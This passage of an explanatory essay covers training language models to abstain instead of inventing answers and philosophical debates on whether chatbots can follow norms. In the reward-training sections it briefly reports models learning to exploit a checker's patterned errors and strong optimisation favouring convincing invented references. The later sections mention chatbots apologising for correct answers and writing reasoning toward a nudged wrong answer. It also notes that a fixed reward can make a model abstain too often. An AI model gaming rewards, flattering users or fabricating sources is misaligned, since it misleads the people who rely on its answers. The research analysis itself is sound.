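Developers can use the same penalty in training. Wei and colleagues changed their reward to +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50 percent. The table gives their averages for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents, and scores per hundred questions calculated from those averages.

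| Training | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 37.7 | −16.4 | −124.6 |
| Abstaining counts as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 52.2 | 4.5 | −90.9 |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 44.4 | 25.6 | −12.0 |

On a leaderboard ranked by accuracy, the model trained to treat abstention as failure would lead by almost 8 points. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the model trained to abstain leads by 21 points. Even that model scores badly at a penalty of 3, because only about 70 percent of the answers it gives are right.

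The new training also reduced the number of correct answers. Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B got 22.7 percent of questions right before any training. Training that counted abstention as wrong left it with 28.6 percent right and 70.6 percent wrong, while the new training left it with 18.6 percent right and 12.9 percent wrong. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks, the model answered only about one question in eleven after the new training, and most of those answers were wrong.

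The training algorithm can make this worse. For each question, it samples a group of answers and trains on how many standard deviations each reward lies above or below the group's average. If a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions, and all of them earn −1, the model learns nothing from the group. If abstaining earns 0 instead, each abstention gets a training signal of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups like this dominate what the model learns about abstention, and that a fixed reward can therefore make it abstain too often.

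The two numbers are the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The size matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. A developer who sets the penalty at 3 therefore can't assume that this algorithm will produce a threshold of 75 percent.

Other researchers vary the reward for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents, which are models that look things up before answering. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention roughly $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's estimated chance of being right before this training. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when $p$ is above one half. On a question with $p = 0.9$, the expected reward is 0.9 for answering and 0.1 for abstaining, which strongly favors answering. A further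 term adjusts the reward if the model abstains too much or too little.

*TIAR* (2026) describes another method, in which users state their own threshold $t$ and an abstention earns $2t-1$. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average, so the model should again answer only when $p$ exceeds $t$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate abstention rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

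Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to abstain, if the examples of abstention use questions unfamiliar to it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. When they used "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, the model learned to abstain more as questions became less familiar. When they assigned that answer to the same number of random questions instead, it abstained at a similar rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

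Reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels in Wei and colleagues' comparison. They gave a question this label if all 256 of a model's attempts at it failed. Without documents, the fine-tuned Llama model got 19.9 percent right and 33.5 percent wrong. The model trained with the three-valued reward got 31.0 percent right and 20.5 percent wrong.

### Feedback on separate parts of an answer

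These rewards suit questions with one short answer. For longer answers, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked raters to check the text against source documents and mark the faulty passages, instead of choosing between whole answers. The researchers then trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness.

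The accuracy model gives each sentence +1 or −1, with a weight of 0.5. The relevance model does the same for each part of a sentence, with a weight of 0.3, and the completeness model scores the whole answer, also with a weight of 0.3. In one example, an answer first claims that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, then correctly says that its boiling point is lower there. The false sentence gets −0.5 for accuracy and the true one +0.5, whereas ordinary preference tuning would give one score for both.

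The language model was T5-large, which is tiny by current standards. The accuracy model rated 74.9 percent of its sentences accurate before this training, 78.1 percent after ordinary preference tuning and 81.6 percent after the finer feedback. The accuracy model was also used in training, so its scores can overstate the improvement, but human raters also found fewer factual errors. When raters compared answers for completeness, they preferred those from the finer feedback in 19.5 percent of cases and those from ordinary preference tuning in 9.5 percent, with ties in the rest. Marking errors took raters about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers.

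The rewards conflict. When Wu and colleagues reduced the relevance weight to 0.2, the model copied more from its sources, and the share of sentences that counted as accurate rose to 86.0 percent, but the share of text that counted as relevant fell from 51.3 to 42.5 percent. When they removed the accuracy reward, the model answered more directly but ignored the sources and invented much more.

### Reward models that don't give the benefit of the doubt

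A reward model can also be wrong about facts. Kang and colleagues showed that it tends to give unfamiliar claims whatever score such claims received in its training data. If those claims were mostly true, perhaps because a more knowledgeable model wrote them, it learns to reward claims that it can't assess. A language model trained with that reward model then learns to invent details.

Their remedy is a conservative reward model. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies and summaries of book and film plots, scored these with an automatic fact-checker, and trained a reward model on the results. The reward model also started from Llama 2 7B, so both models lacked much the same knowledge. Llama had mostly got the facts wrong in text the reward model couldn't assess, so the reward model learned to give such text low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on text from GPT-3.5,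 and it greatly overestimated the scores of answers on unfamiliar subjects.

Each true fact earned 2 points and each false one lost 3. A claim with probability $p$ of being true therefore adds $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ points on average, and belongs in the answer only if $p$ is above 60 percent. The threshold applies to each claim separately, so a model can leave out a doubtful date and still write the rest of the biography.

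The conservative reward model led to far fewer false facts than the standard one and about as many true ones, though answers on unfamiliar subjects became less detailed. Asked about the television series *Sam and Friends*, the model with only supervised fine-tuning invented a small yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward described it as short films featuring puppets. This is an improvement, but Kang and colleagues trained models for particular kinds of writing, not for general conversation.

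### Rewards checked against documents

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, checked answers against the web during training. One language model splits each answer into claims and then checks them against search results. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$B$ is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The terms reward accuracy, detail and overall quality. The researchers found they needed the quality term. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration lawyer and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

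The main model used $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$. Training Llama 3.1 8B with these settings raised the share of supported claims from 45.0 to 68.1 percent across six benchmarks, and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new answers 54.4 percent of the time. Without the quality term, the share of supported claims reached 69.7 percent, but the judge preferred the new answers only 43.5 percent of the time. Replacing the quality term with a reward for detail produced the highest share of supported claims, 74.5 percent, but also the lowest preference rate, 36.9 percent.

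The formula also explains why many unsupported claims remain. If we ignore the other terms, an extra claim raises $F/(T+1)$ whenever its chance of being supported exceeds $F/(T+1)$. For an answer with nine of ten claims supported, that threshold is about 82 percent, but with five of ten it is about 45 percent. The threshold falls as the answer gets worse, whereas Kang and colleagues' reward keeps it at 60 percent.

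A stricter reward fails an answer for any inconsistency with the retrieved documents. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses this reward as a baseline, describes it as a sparse but robust signal. The reward also strongly favors short answers. If each claim is independently 95 percent likely to pass, an answer with five claims passes 77 percent of the time and one with twenty passes 36 percent of the time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a prepared list of facts to reward coverage and a separate reward model to judge truthfulness, so it doesn't need to search during training.

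Training on checkable tasks in other subjects does not seem to solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason largely through verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming. On the same six benchmarks, documents supported 44.7 percent of its claims, compared with 55.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues suspect the training neglected factual accuracy, though the two models may differ in other ways.

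### Contested questions and flawed checkers

A scoring rule needs someone to decide which answers are right. Kalai and colleagues assume that every plausible answer is either valid or an error. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala counts a statement as a fact if it can occur in the kind of documents used for training. This makes little difference for birthdays, but it matters for questions on which economists disagree, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment. If the reward treats one side as correct, the model learns to take that side.

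Abstaining doesn't help much on disputed questions either, because "I don't know" hides how much is known and what is disputed. A model could instead report the main positions and the evidence for each. A checker can verify that an economist published a particular estimate, but someone still has to decide which positions to include. Preference labels remain useful for that decision, though they carry the weaknesses of raters' judgement.

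Questions with clear answers still need a reliable checker. Suppose the checker passes every true answer but also 30 percent of false ones. With a penalty of 3, answering then scores better than abstaining once the model is about 64 percent sure, instead of 75. If the checker passes three-quarters of false answers, guessing always scores better than abstaining. Higher penalties need better checkers, because a true answer that is wrongly rejected loses more points. With a penalty of 9, a checker that rejects more than one true answer in ten makes abstaining the best choice even when the model is certain.

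Such accuracy is hard to reach for long answers. Wu and colleagues' factual reward model matched human labels only 77.8 percent of the time, even with the source documents supplied. It often failed on sentences that rephrased a source instead of copying it. Because its mistakes followed a pattern, a model in training could learn to exploit them.

Careful checking also takes resources. Chen and colleagues reduced the time to check an answer from two minutes to less than five seconds, but used 32 high-end processors for checking alone, as many as for updating the model. For the final evaluation they switched to the original version of the checker, which used different language models, to reduce the risk that their model had merely learned to score well with one checker. Both versions follow the same procedure, though, so both may wrongly accept the same false claim. They did not have people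 verify the answers, which they estimated would cost about $4 each, because of the expense.

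## The view that a word predictor is not bound by norms

Better labels and scoring change which answers a model is likely to give. In *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms* (2023), Jacob Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argue that this isn't enough for people to trust a chatbot as they trust each other. In their view, people mostly avoid saying the wrong thing because they have something to lose, and a chatbot has nothing to lose.

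### Conforming to norms and being bound by them

Browning and LeCun start from the many ways a remark can go wrong. It can be dishonest, irrelevant, confusing or offensive, or true but in the wrong tone. Sometimes one should say nothing at all. For GPT-3, they say, a wrong response was simply an unlikely one. With ChatGPT, human raters added the requirement that a person should find the answer appropriate, but an invented reference can meet both requirements.

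People manage better because most conversations, such as ordering in a restaurant, follow loose scripts governed by social norms. A tourist who doesn't speak the language can still order by pointing, because he knows how customers and waiters are supposed to behave.

Conforming to a norm means behaving as it requires, for whatever reason, while being bound by it also means facing sanctions for breaking it. Browning and LeCun add that childhood trains people's emotions to fit the norms, so that they feel shame when caught in a lie and anger when others behave indecently. These feelings help people respond quickly and predict how others will react to a remark. One lie can make others doubt a person's whole character, so even selfish people mostly follow the norms.

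A scholar who can't find a source for a sentence could easily make one up, since she knows the format of a citation as well as any chatbot. She doesn't, partly because it would be dishonest and partly because a colleague who looked it up might never trust her footnotes again. On Browning and LeCun's account, a chatbot has neither reason. Its answers are usually acceptable because it predicts how conversations normally go. But people also write abuse and conspiracy theories online, and a slightly different prompt can make those the likely continuation. They add that a chatbot may apologise for a correct answer if the user says it was wrong.

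Browning and LeCun think chatbots are useful for tasks with clear scripts and plenty of leeway, such as running a fantasy game or drafting advertising copy. They are pessimistic about trusting chatbots because they think chatbots make too many kinds of error for developers to correct, and that a speaker can't be reliable without caring what others think. Either claim could be true without the other. Critics of language models often add that a system trained to predict the next word cannot plan what it says. The essay doesn't argue this, but if true, it would help explain why chatbots blunder.

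### What a tuned model is asked to predict

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) explains what it means to say that a model only predicts. Someone who gives a base model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, as "little star" is after "Twinkle twinkle". The model performs the same operation in both cases, although a reader sees the first as a fact and the second as a nursery rhyme.

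Shanahan thinks tuning only slightly changes the question we ask a language model. He imagines a politician called Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half loathes. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or a crude insult. After RLHF, the question becomes which words "that users and raters would most approve of" are most likely to follow. If the raters' instructions favoured neutrality, the answer might be "a well-known politician". He grants that tuning can improve factual accuracy and reduce fabrication, but says the result is still a "slightly skewed" model of human language.

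The size of the skew depends on the training. With strong optimisation, as in the earlier worked example, raters' mild preference for invented references can produce a model that nearly always invents them. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an explainer on the advocacy website If Anyone Builds It, argues that outputs shaped by reinforcement learning are no longer pure predictions, because the training also steers them towards success at a task.

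The kind of reward matters too. If a program checks answers against the facts, then by Shanahan's own reasoning the question becomes which likely words the program would accept. He also says that the mechanisms inside a bare language model cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth, but Wei and colleagues' results make this hard to accept without qualification. When their training stopped counting abstention as an error, the wrong-answer rate of the Llama model without documents fell by 43 points and its right-answer rate by only 6, so something inside the model must correlate with being right.

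Shanahan could reply that a correlation with truth is not a concept of truth. On his account, a system has beliefs in the full sense only if it can update them in response to evidence from the world. This affects whether we should say that the model knows anything, but it matters less to our user, who would be content with a model that gave real references and said so when it had none.

### Whether predicting one word at a time rules out planning

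People often avoid a blunder because they see it coming. A careful writer, for example, would make sure they had a source before writing "A good source for this is", because almost any natural continuation names one.

Many people have the intuition that next-word predictors are bad at planning. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) say that this intuition treats two different problems as one. During training, developers use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word from the correct preceding text, even where it would have written something else. In use, the model has to continue from its own words and can't change them. Each stage can cause its own planning failures, and these failures need different solutions.

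Researchers have recently been looking for plans inside models through experiments. To plan, a model must represent a later word before writing it (forward planning), and that representation must influence the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning). Researchers test for this by changing the model's internal activity and seeing whether the text changes. Being able to read a future word from that activity isn't enough. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that one could predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting this way takes no planning.

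Lindsey and colleagues did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The change affected the middle of the line as well as the last word. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce.

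Hanna and Ameisen studied five open Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. The researchers found features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) representing "accountant" before the article appeared. Switching these off made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because the models choose "a" by default.

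The same models showed much less planning in couplets. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen altered the features that represented its rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so they were planning forward. But the middle of that second line did not lead to the new rhyme any more easily than the middle of the original second line did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several words ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

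Maar and colleagues attribute planning to language models more readily. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To steer a model towards a rhyme, they took its average internal activity at the end of lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another rhyme, and added the difference at a single point in the text. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the middle of the line had prepared for it. Steering also changed whether models wrote "a" or "an" before the answer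 to a question. Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that language models don't always plan ahead. They gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which ended its couplet with "a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" had no effect until the last word, so the model seems to have improvised. On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which requires the number 1 near the end of the command. When they suppressed the feature for "1" several steps earlier, the model closed the bracket too soon and the program failed its test.

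Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Nainani and colleagues look for a plan to use a particular word, so they would count a model that settled on a sound early and a word late as improvising. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, but Hanna and Ameisen left both in place when they tested the altered lines, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words in between.

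All three studies contradict the claim that next-word prediction excludes planning, but they suggest that internal plans in smaller models are short and unreliable. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that teacher forcing is partly responsible, because a model that fails to plan for "an" in training is still given the correct "an" before it predicts "accountant". Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so it may create more pressure to plan. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) offer another explanation for short-sighted plans. They argue that a model's own accumulating output, which differs subtly from natural language, affects how it plans. None of the open models tested had more than 32 billion parameters, and the studies did not cover plans that a model writes out before answering.

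Planning would not make a model honest. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote out reasoning that led to it. A model could plan an invented reference in the same way and write a sentence to fit it.

### Whether there are too many errors to correct

Browning and LeCun call the developers' approach reactive. Companies retool their chatbots after something goes wrong, but users who want to break the system then find something new, and nobody can predict every way a chatbot can be wrong. This fairly describes some repairs, such as blocking a phrase or adding a stock refusal on one topic.

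Tuning can teach general tendencies as well as individual corrections. A reward model scores answers that no rater has seen. Kang and colleagues' model, trained on examples of abstention, learned to abstain more as questions became less familiar. One rule can also cover an unlimited number of errors. "Cite only works that exist" excludes every invented reference, so the developer would not need to anticipate each one. A program could enforce the rule by looking up each title in a catalogue before the user sees the answer, although catalogues have gaps and the lookup would not show whether a real paper supported the user's sentence.

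Human sanctions are reactive too. A colleague can object to a fake footnote only after the scholar has written it. Sanctions work because people apply the lesson to cases that nobody has punished yet. Finding out whether language models do this requires tests of norm learning, because the number of possible errors doesn't settle the question.

Browning and LeCun make a stronger case about the errors that remain. If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and one in ten thousand contains an invented reference, it still produces 10,000 invented references a day. The remaining errors are also likely to be hard to find. In the earlier example, raters caught only the clumsy inventions, and strong optimisation made the convincing ones more common. More rounds of the same correction would not have helped, because the raters could not recognise the convincing inventions as errors.

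### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

Browning and LeCun say that we expect human speakers to be committed to what they say. Philosophers often describe this commitment as a norm of assertion, a rule about when one may state something as fact. One such rule is that a speaker may assert only what they know. If a chatbot asserts nothing, it cannot break this norm, and a reference it invents might not count as a false statement by the chatbot.

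On a common view, a sincere assertion requires a belief and an intention to communicate it. In Shanahan's example, Alice asks which country lies south of Rwanda, and her friend Bob and a simple chatbot both answer Burundi. Unlike the chatbot, Bob knows that a person has asked him, has some idea of what she wants to know, and could check an atlas if she doubted him. Shanahan therefore thinks we speak loosely if we say the chatbot knows the answer, though he allows that we might one day rightly say this of a more complex system.

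Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that we should not call false outputs hallucinations, because the word suggests that the system normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. Like DeVilling, they draw on Frankfurt's account of bullshit. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which isn't. They say ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has intentions. This applies to its true outputs as well, since it produces real and fake references in the same way.

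Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models lack those intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false, and conclude that her intention must help determine what she said. They extend this to words that aren't obviously ambiguous, because the same sounds could belong to countless possible languages and a speaker's intention is needed to select one.

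Citations are a hard case for this view. A librarian can take the author, title and year from a chatbot's answer, search for them, and find that no such work exists. This test seems to require only the usual conventions of citation, whatever produced the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can use a model's outputs to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge, and deny only that the outputs literally mean anything.

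Other philosophers look for another source of meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reports Steffen Koch's proposal that a name in a model's output refers to the person the writers of the training text were talking about, because the model continues a chain of communication that began with them. The paper rejects this proposal but argues that outputs can still have meaning and be true or false because of the intentions behind the system's design. On that view, an invented reference can be false even if the chatbot intends nothing.

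Some philosophers also think a model might have enough of a mind to assert things. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) cites Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations at least somewhat like beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein assume that beliefs, desires and intentions involve both internal representations and dispositions to act, and they examine models for each. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disputes to deeper disagreements about language and thought, so experiments on models may not be enough to resolve them.

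A compromise is to treat the output as if it were an assertion. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call a machine's output quasi-testimony when it strikes users as testimony and they expect it to be true. The standard it should meet comes from the one for human testimony. Fintan Mallory compares talking to a chatbot to a game of make-believe. Magnus and colleagues explain the idea with the example of someone who directs a friend to a patch of sky by mentioning Orion's belt. Neither believes there is a hunter up there, but the pretence is useful because it draws attention to real stars. A user can likewise treat a chatbot's words as claims about the world and then decide whether to believe them.

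Magnus and colleagues accept this account for the sake of argument but think it fails for apologies. In one example, a user opened a chat by telling Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and that the user's trust was important to it. In a serious apology, the speaker accepts responsibility and commits to doing better. The user learns nothing about the world by pretending that Copilot has done so, and Copilot's next answer may be just as wrong. The paper compares such apologies to the recorded message a bank plays to callers on hold.

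This gives some support to Browning and LeCun's point about commitment. A reader can treat an invented reference as a claim, look it up and reject it. But the reader can't hold the chatbot to anything by accepting its apology. Magnus and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's apologies could still be informative if it apologised more for serious mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. That would require it to track its errors, but not to feel remorse.

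### Reliability without caring

People rely on thermometers, though a thermometer doesn't care whether it is right. Shanahan gives an example closer to language models, a theorem prover, which is a program that derives conclusions by formal rules. We can trust it because its computation mirrors valid steps of logic. He would not trust a language model's reasoning in this way unless someone found a similar mechanism inside it, though he thinks developers could embed the model in a larger program that does follow the rules.

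A good record can also justify trust. Browning and LeCun say that we trust people who have been reliable and respectful in the past, without examining their brains. The same could hold for a chatbot that had supplied thousands of references and almost never invented one. Browning and LeCun would probably answer that a record covers only familiar kinds of cases, while a person who cares about honesty will try to be honest in unfamiliar ones too. Caring about honesty is an advantage in open-ended conversation, but it matters less for a narrow task like finding references, which developers can test on many examples.

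Caring about one's reputation is also different from caring about the truth. Frankfurt's bullshitter may bluff because he cares about his reputation. Concern for reputation makes people more accurate when others are likely to check what they say. Otherwise it encourages them to look right, which is also what unchecked preference labels reward.

Even if a chatbot can't be sanctioned, the company that built it or the person who uses its output can be. Browning and LeCun acknowledge that companies worry about their chatbots' reputations and spend heavily on improving them. How well such sanctions work depends on how often people notice errors. Suppose the developer loses 5 points of goodwill when a user notices an invented reference, and 1 point when the chatbot disappoints a user by replying "I found none". If users notice one invented reference in ten, the developer loses an average of 0.5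 points for each one and does better with a chatbot that invents references. If they notice three in ten, the average loss is 1.5 points, and the developer does better with the honest reply.

Users have more reason to check references when they put their own names to the result. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined lawyers who had filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT invented. Someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true faces no such penalty and may never look up the reference. A company that fears only losing customers has little reason to prevent inventions its customers never notice, but a scholar with a conscience would leave out a fake source even if she were sure nobody would check.

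## The view that models should be trained on norms instead of preferences

Browning and LeCun doubt that a chatbot can be bound by norms, but developers might still train one to behave as norms require. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that developers should do this instead of trying to satisfy people's preferences. They think preference tuning already trains models on norms to some extent, because raters mostly judge whether an answer meets a standard.

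### What a rater's choice expresses

A rater who compares two answers to our user's request for a source applies the developer's standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, as well as they can. The rater isn't writing the essay and has no use for either answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the rater's verdict a goodness-of-a-kind judgement. A dog show judge makes one when she gives first prize to a poodle, even if she would rather own a terrier.

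If a label records a judgement about truthfulness, a rater who chose an invented reference over "I found none" has made a mistake, and the developer has reason to discount the label or find a rater who knows the subject. If labels recorded tastes, the rater couldn't be wrong, any more than someone who prefers tea to coffee.

The mathematics of tuning is the same whether developers treat ratings as preferences or norms, but the two views differ in what developers ask raters and how they handle disagreement. For instance, researchers trained InstructGPT's reward model to a standard that put helpfulness first, but tested the final model against a standard that put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

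Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reject preferences as the target even if developers could measure them perfectly. People's preferences change as they learn, and sometimes adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Suppose a student wants any reference that looks right the night before a deadline, but a week later, after a tutor has looked it up, wishes the chatbot had admitted finding none. The two preferences conflict, and neither obviously counts for more. The student's reasons are more informative than either preference. If she values honest work, the chatbot should have admitted that it found no reference.

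### Standards that fit a role

On this view, the right standard for an AI system depends on its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. For a general-purpose chatbot, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person wants, admits when a choice is hard, respects the person's values as well as their immediate requests, and won't harm others on their behalf.

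This ideal gives little guidance on factual accuracy, but a more specific role can provide it. For example, a reference librarian who made up a title would be doing the job badly, even if the reader left satisfied.

Someone still has to decide what the standards are and whether an answer meets them. Developers usually pool the labels of many raters, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, each voter ranks the options and gives each a point for every option ranked below it.

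Suppose ten raters rank three replies to our user: an invented reference, a bare "none found", and "none found" with advice on where to look. Seven raters don't check the reference, and they rank it first and the bare reply last. Three do check, and they rank the advice first and the invented reference last. With two points for first place and one for second, the invented reference wins with 14 points to 13 for the advice and 3 for the bare reply. If one of the seven also checks and ranks the replies as the other three did, the advice wins by 14 to 12, though most raters still rank the invented reference first. The winner therefore depends on how many raters check, even though the reference is fake in both cases.

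The remedy could be to give some people's views more weight than others'. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but copyright holders could have a veto. For harmful content, developers could give more weight to the raters it affects most, who also tend to know the most about it. By the same reasoning, a rater who has searched for a reference and found that it doesn't exist could overrule any number of raters who haven't looked.

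### How sanctions make norms

A developer who wants to train on norms also needs to know what a norm is and how anyone learns it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, build their definition from conventions. Approving and disapproving can be conventional too. A behaviour is a norm when a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval, shared across a large group of strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. (They count approval as a sanction too. Here the word still means only a cost.)

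A convention alone can't stop people from doing something they would rather do, but a norm can, because breaking it brings penalties. Norms can also spread through people who never perform the behaviour; for example, someone who has never written a paper can still condemn a scholar for a fake footnote.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones. Laws and proverbs are explicit. The norm for how close to stand to someone in conversation is implicit, because people recognise a breach but have no agreed wording for the rule. "Cite only works that exist" is explicit, so a developer can write it into a chatbot's instructions. The norm for how sure to sound about a half-remembered source is probably closer to implicit, and a model would have to learn it from examples.

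Leibo and colleagues describe following norms as something close to next-word prediction, in which a person completes a pattern given the situation and what they remember. Putting a hand in a fire never occurs to most people as an option, so they don't need to recall that fire burns and weigh the pain. Likewise, most scholars probably never consider inventing a reference. If this account is right, the fact that a chatbot predicts words doesn't show that it can't follow norms. Leibo and colleagues offer the model as a useful way of talking, though, and don't claim that it describes what people really are.

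Training data can also leave out part of a norm. Leibo and colleagues point out that people usually state only their first choice ("this is how we do it around here"). If two groups want opposite things but would both accept the same compromise as their second choice, a newcomer who hears only first choices learns the two extremes and not the compromise. References may have a similar problem. A published bibliography lists the works a scholar cited but not the claims she dropped because she couldn't find a source, so a base model is trained on many references but few examples of the omissions that the norm also requires.

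Leibo and colleagues conclude that developers should not look for one standard of appropriateness for all chatbots. They think current systems too often sound like a company's customer-service representative, whatever the setting. Swearing is acceptable in a tool for writing comedy but not in a kindergarten teacher's assistant, so they would prefer many systems that different communities can customise.

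### Norms for different kinds of conversation

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that even the standard of truthfulness a chatbot should meet depends on the purpose of the conversation. They start with the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers follow four maxims: they give as much information as the conversation needs, say only what they believe true and have adequate evidence for, stay relevant, and speak clearly.

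An invented reference can satisfy three of the four maxims by being the right length, relevant to the request and clear. It fails only the maxim about truth and evidence, which is the hardest to check by reading the answer.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare three kinds of conversation. Scientific discussion aims at knowledge, so it needs accuracy and evidence, and published papers must support most of their claims with citations. Political discussion aims to let people who disagree live and work together, so civility and sincerity are important. Storytelling aims at originality, and facts often don't matter. If a novelist asks for a fictional professor's bibliography, invented references are correct.

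How much evidence a claim needs also depends on how harmful an error would be. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of scientists deciding whether a chemical is toxic. If the scientists require a lot of evidence before calling a chemical toxic, they rarely condemn a safe one, which benefits its producers, but they pass more dangerous ones, which harms consumers. Setting the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose requires the same kind of judgment, about how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

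Context also affects what a statement means. In a summary of their work, *In conversation with AI* (2022), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that a scientific chatbot should call Proxima Centauri the closest star to Earth only after checking the facts. The statement is literally false, since the Sun is closer. An astronomer would take it to mean the closest star apart from the Sun, but a program that compared the sentence with a table of distances might reject it.

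### Whether following norms would make answers correct

A model can follow the norms of a conversation and still be wrong, if those norms don't require what it says to be true. Philosophers have proposed several norms of assertion that do require truth, or something close to it.

The simplest norm of assertion is that one may assert only what is true. Matthew Weiner defends it in *Must We Know What We Say?* (2005). Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) for the stricter rule that one may assert only what one knows. Suppose a lottery has been drawn but nobody has announced the result. It seems wrong to tell a ticket holder flatly "Your ticket didn't win" just because the odds were against it, even though the statement is almost certainly true. Williamson argues that it is wrong because the speaker doesn't know that the ticket lost.

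Weiner replies that we sometimes accept assertions from people who don't know. An experienced naval captain can properly say that the French will wait until nightfall to attack, though he has only a well-founded hunch. Weiner explains the lottery case by combining the truth norm with general norms of conversation.

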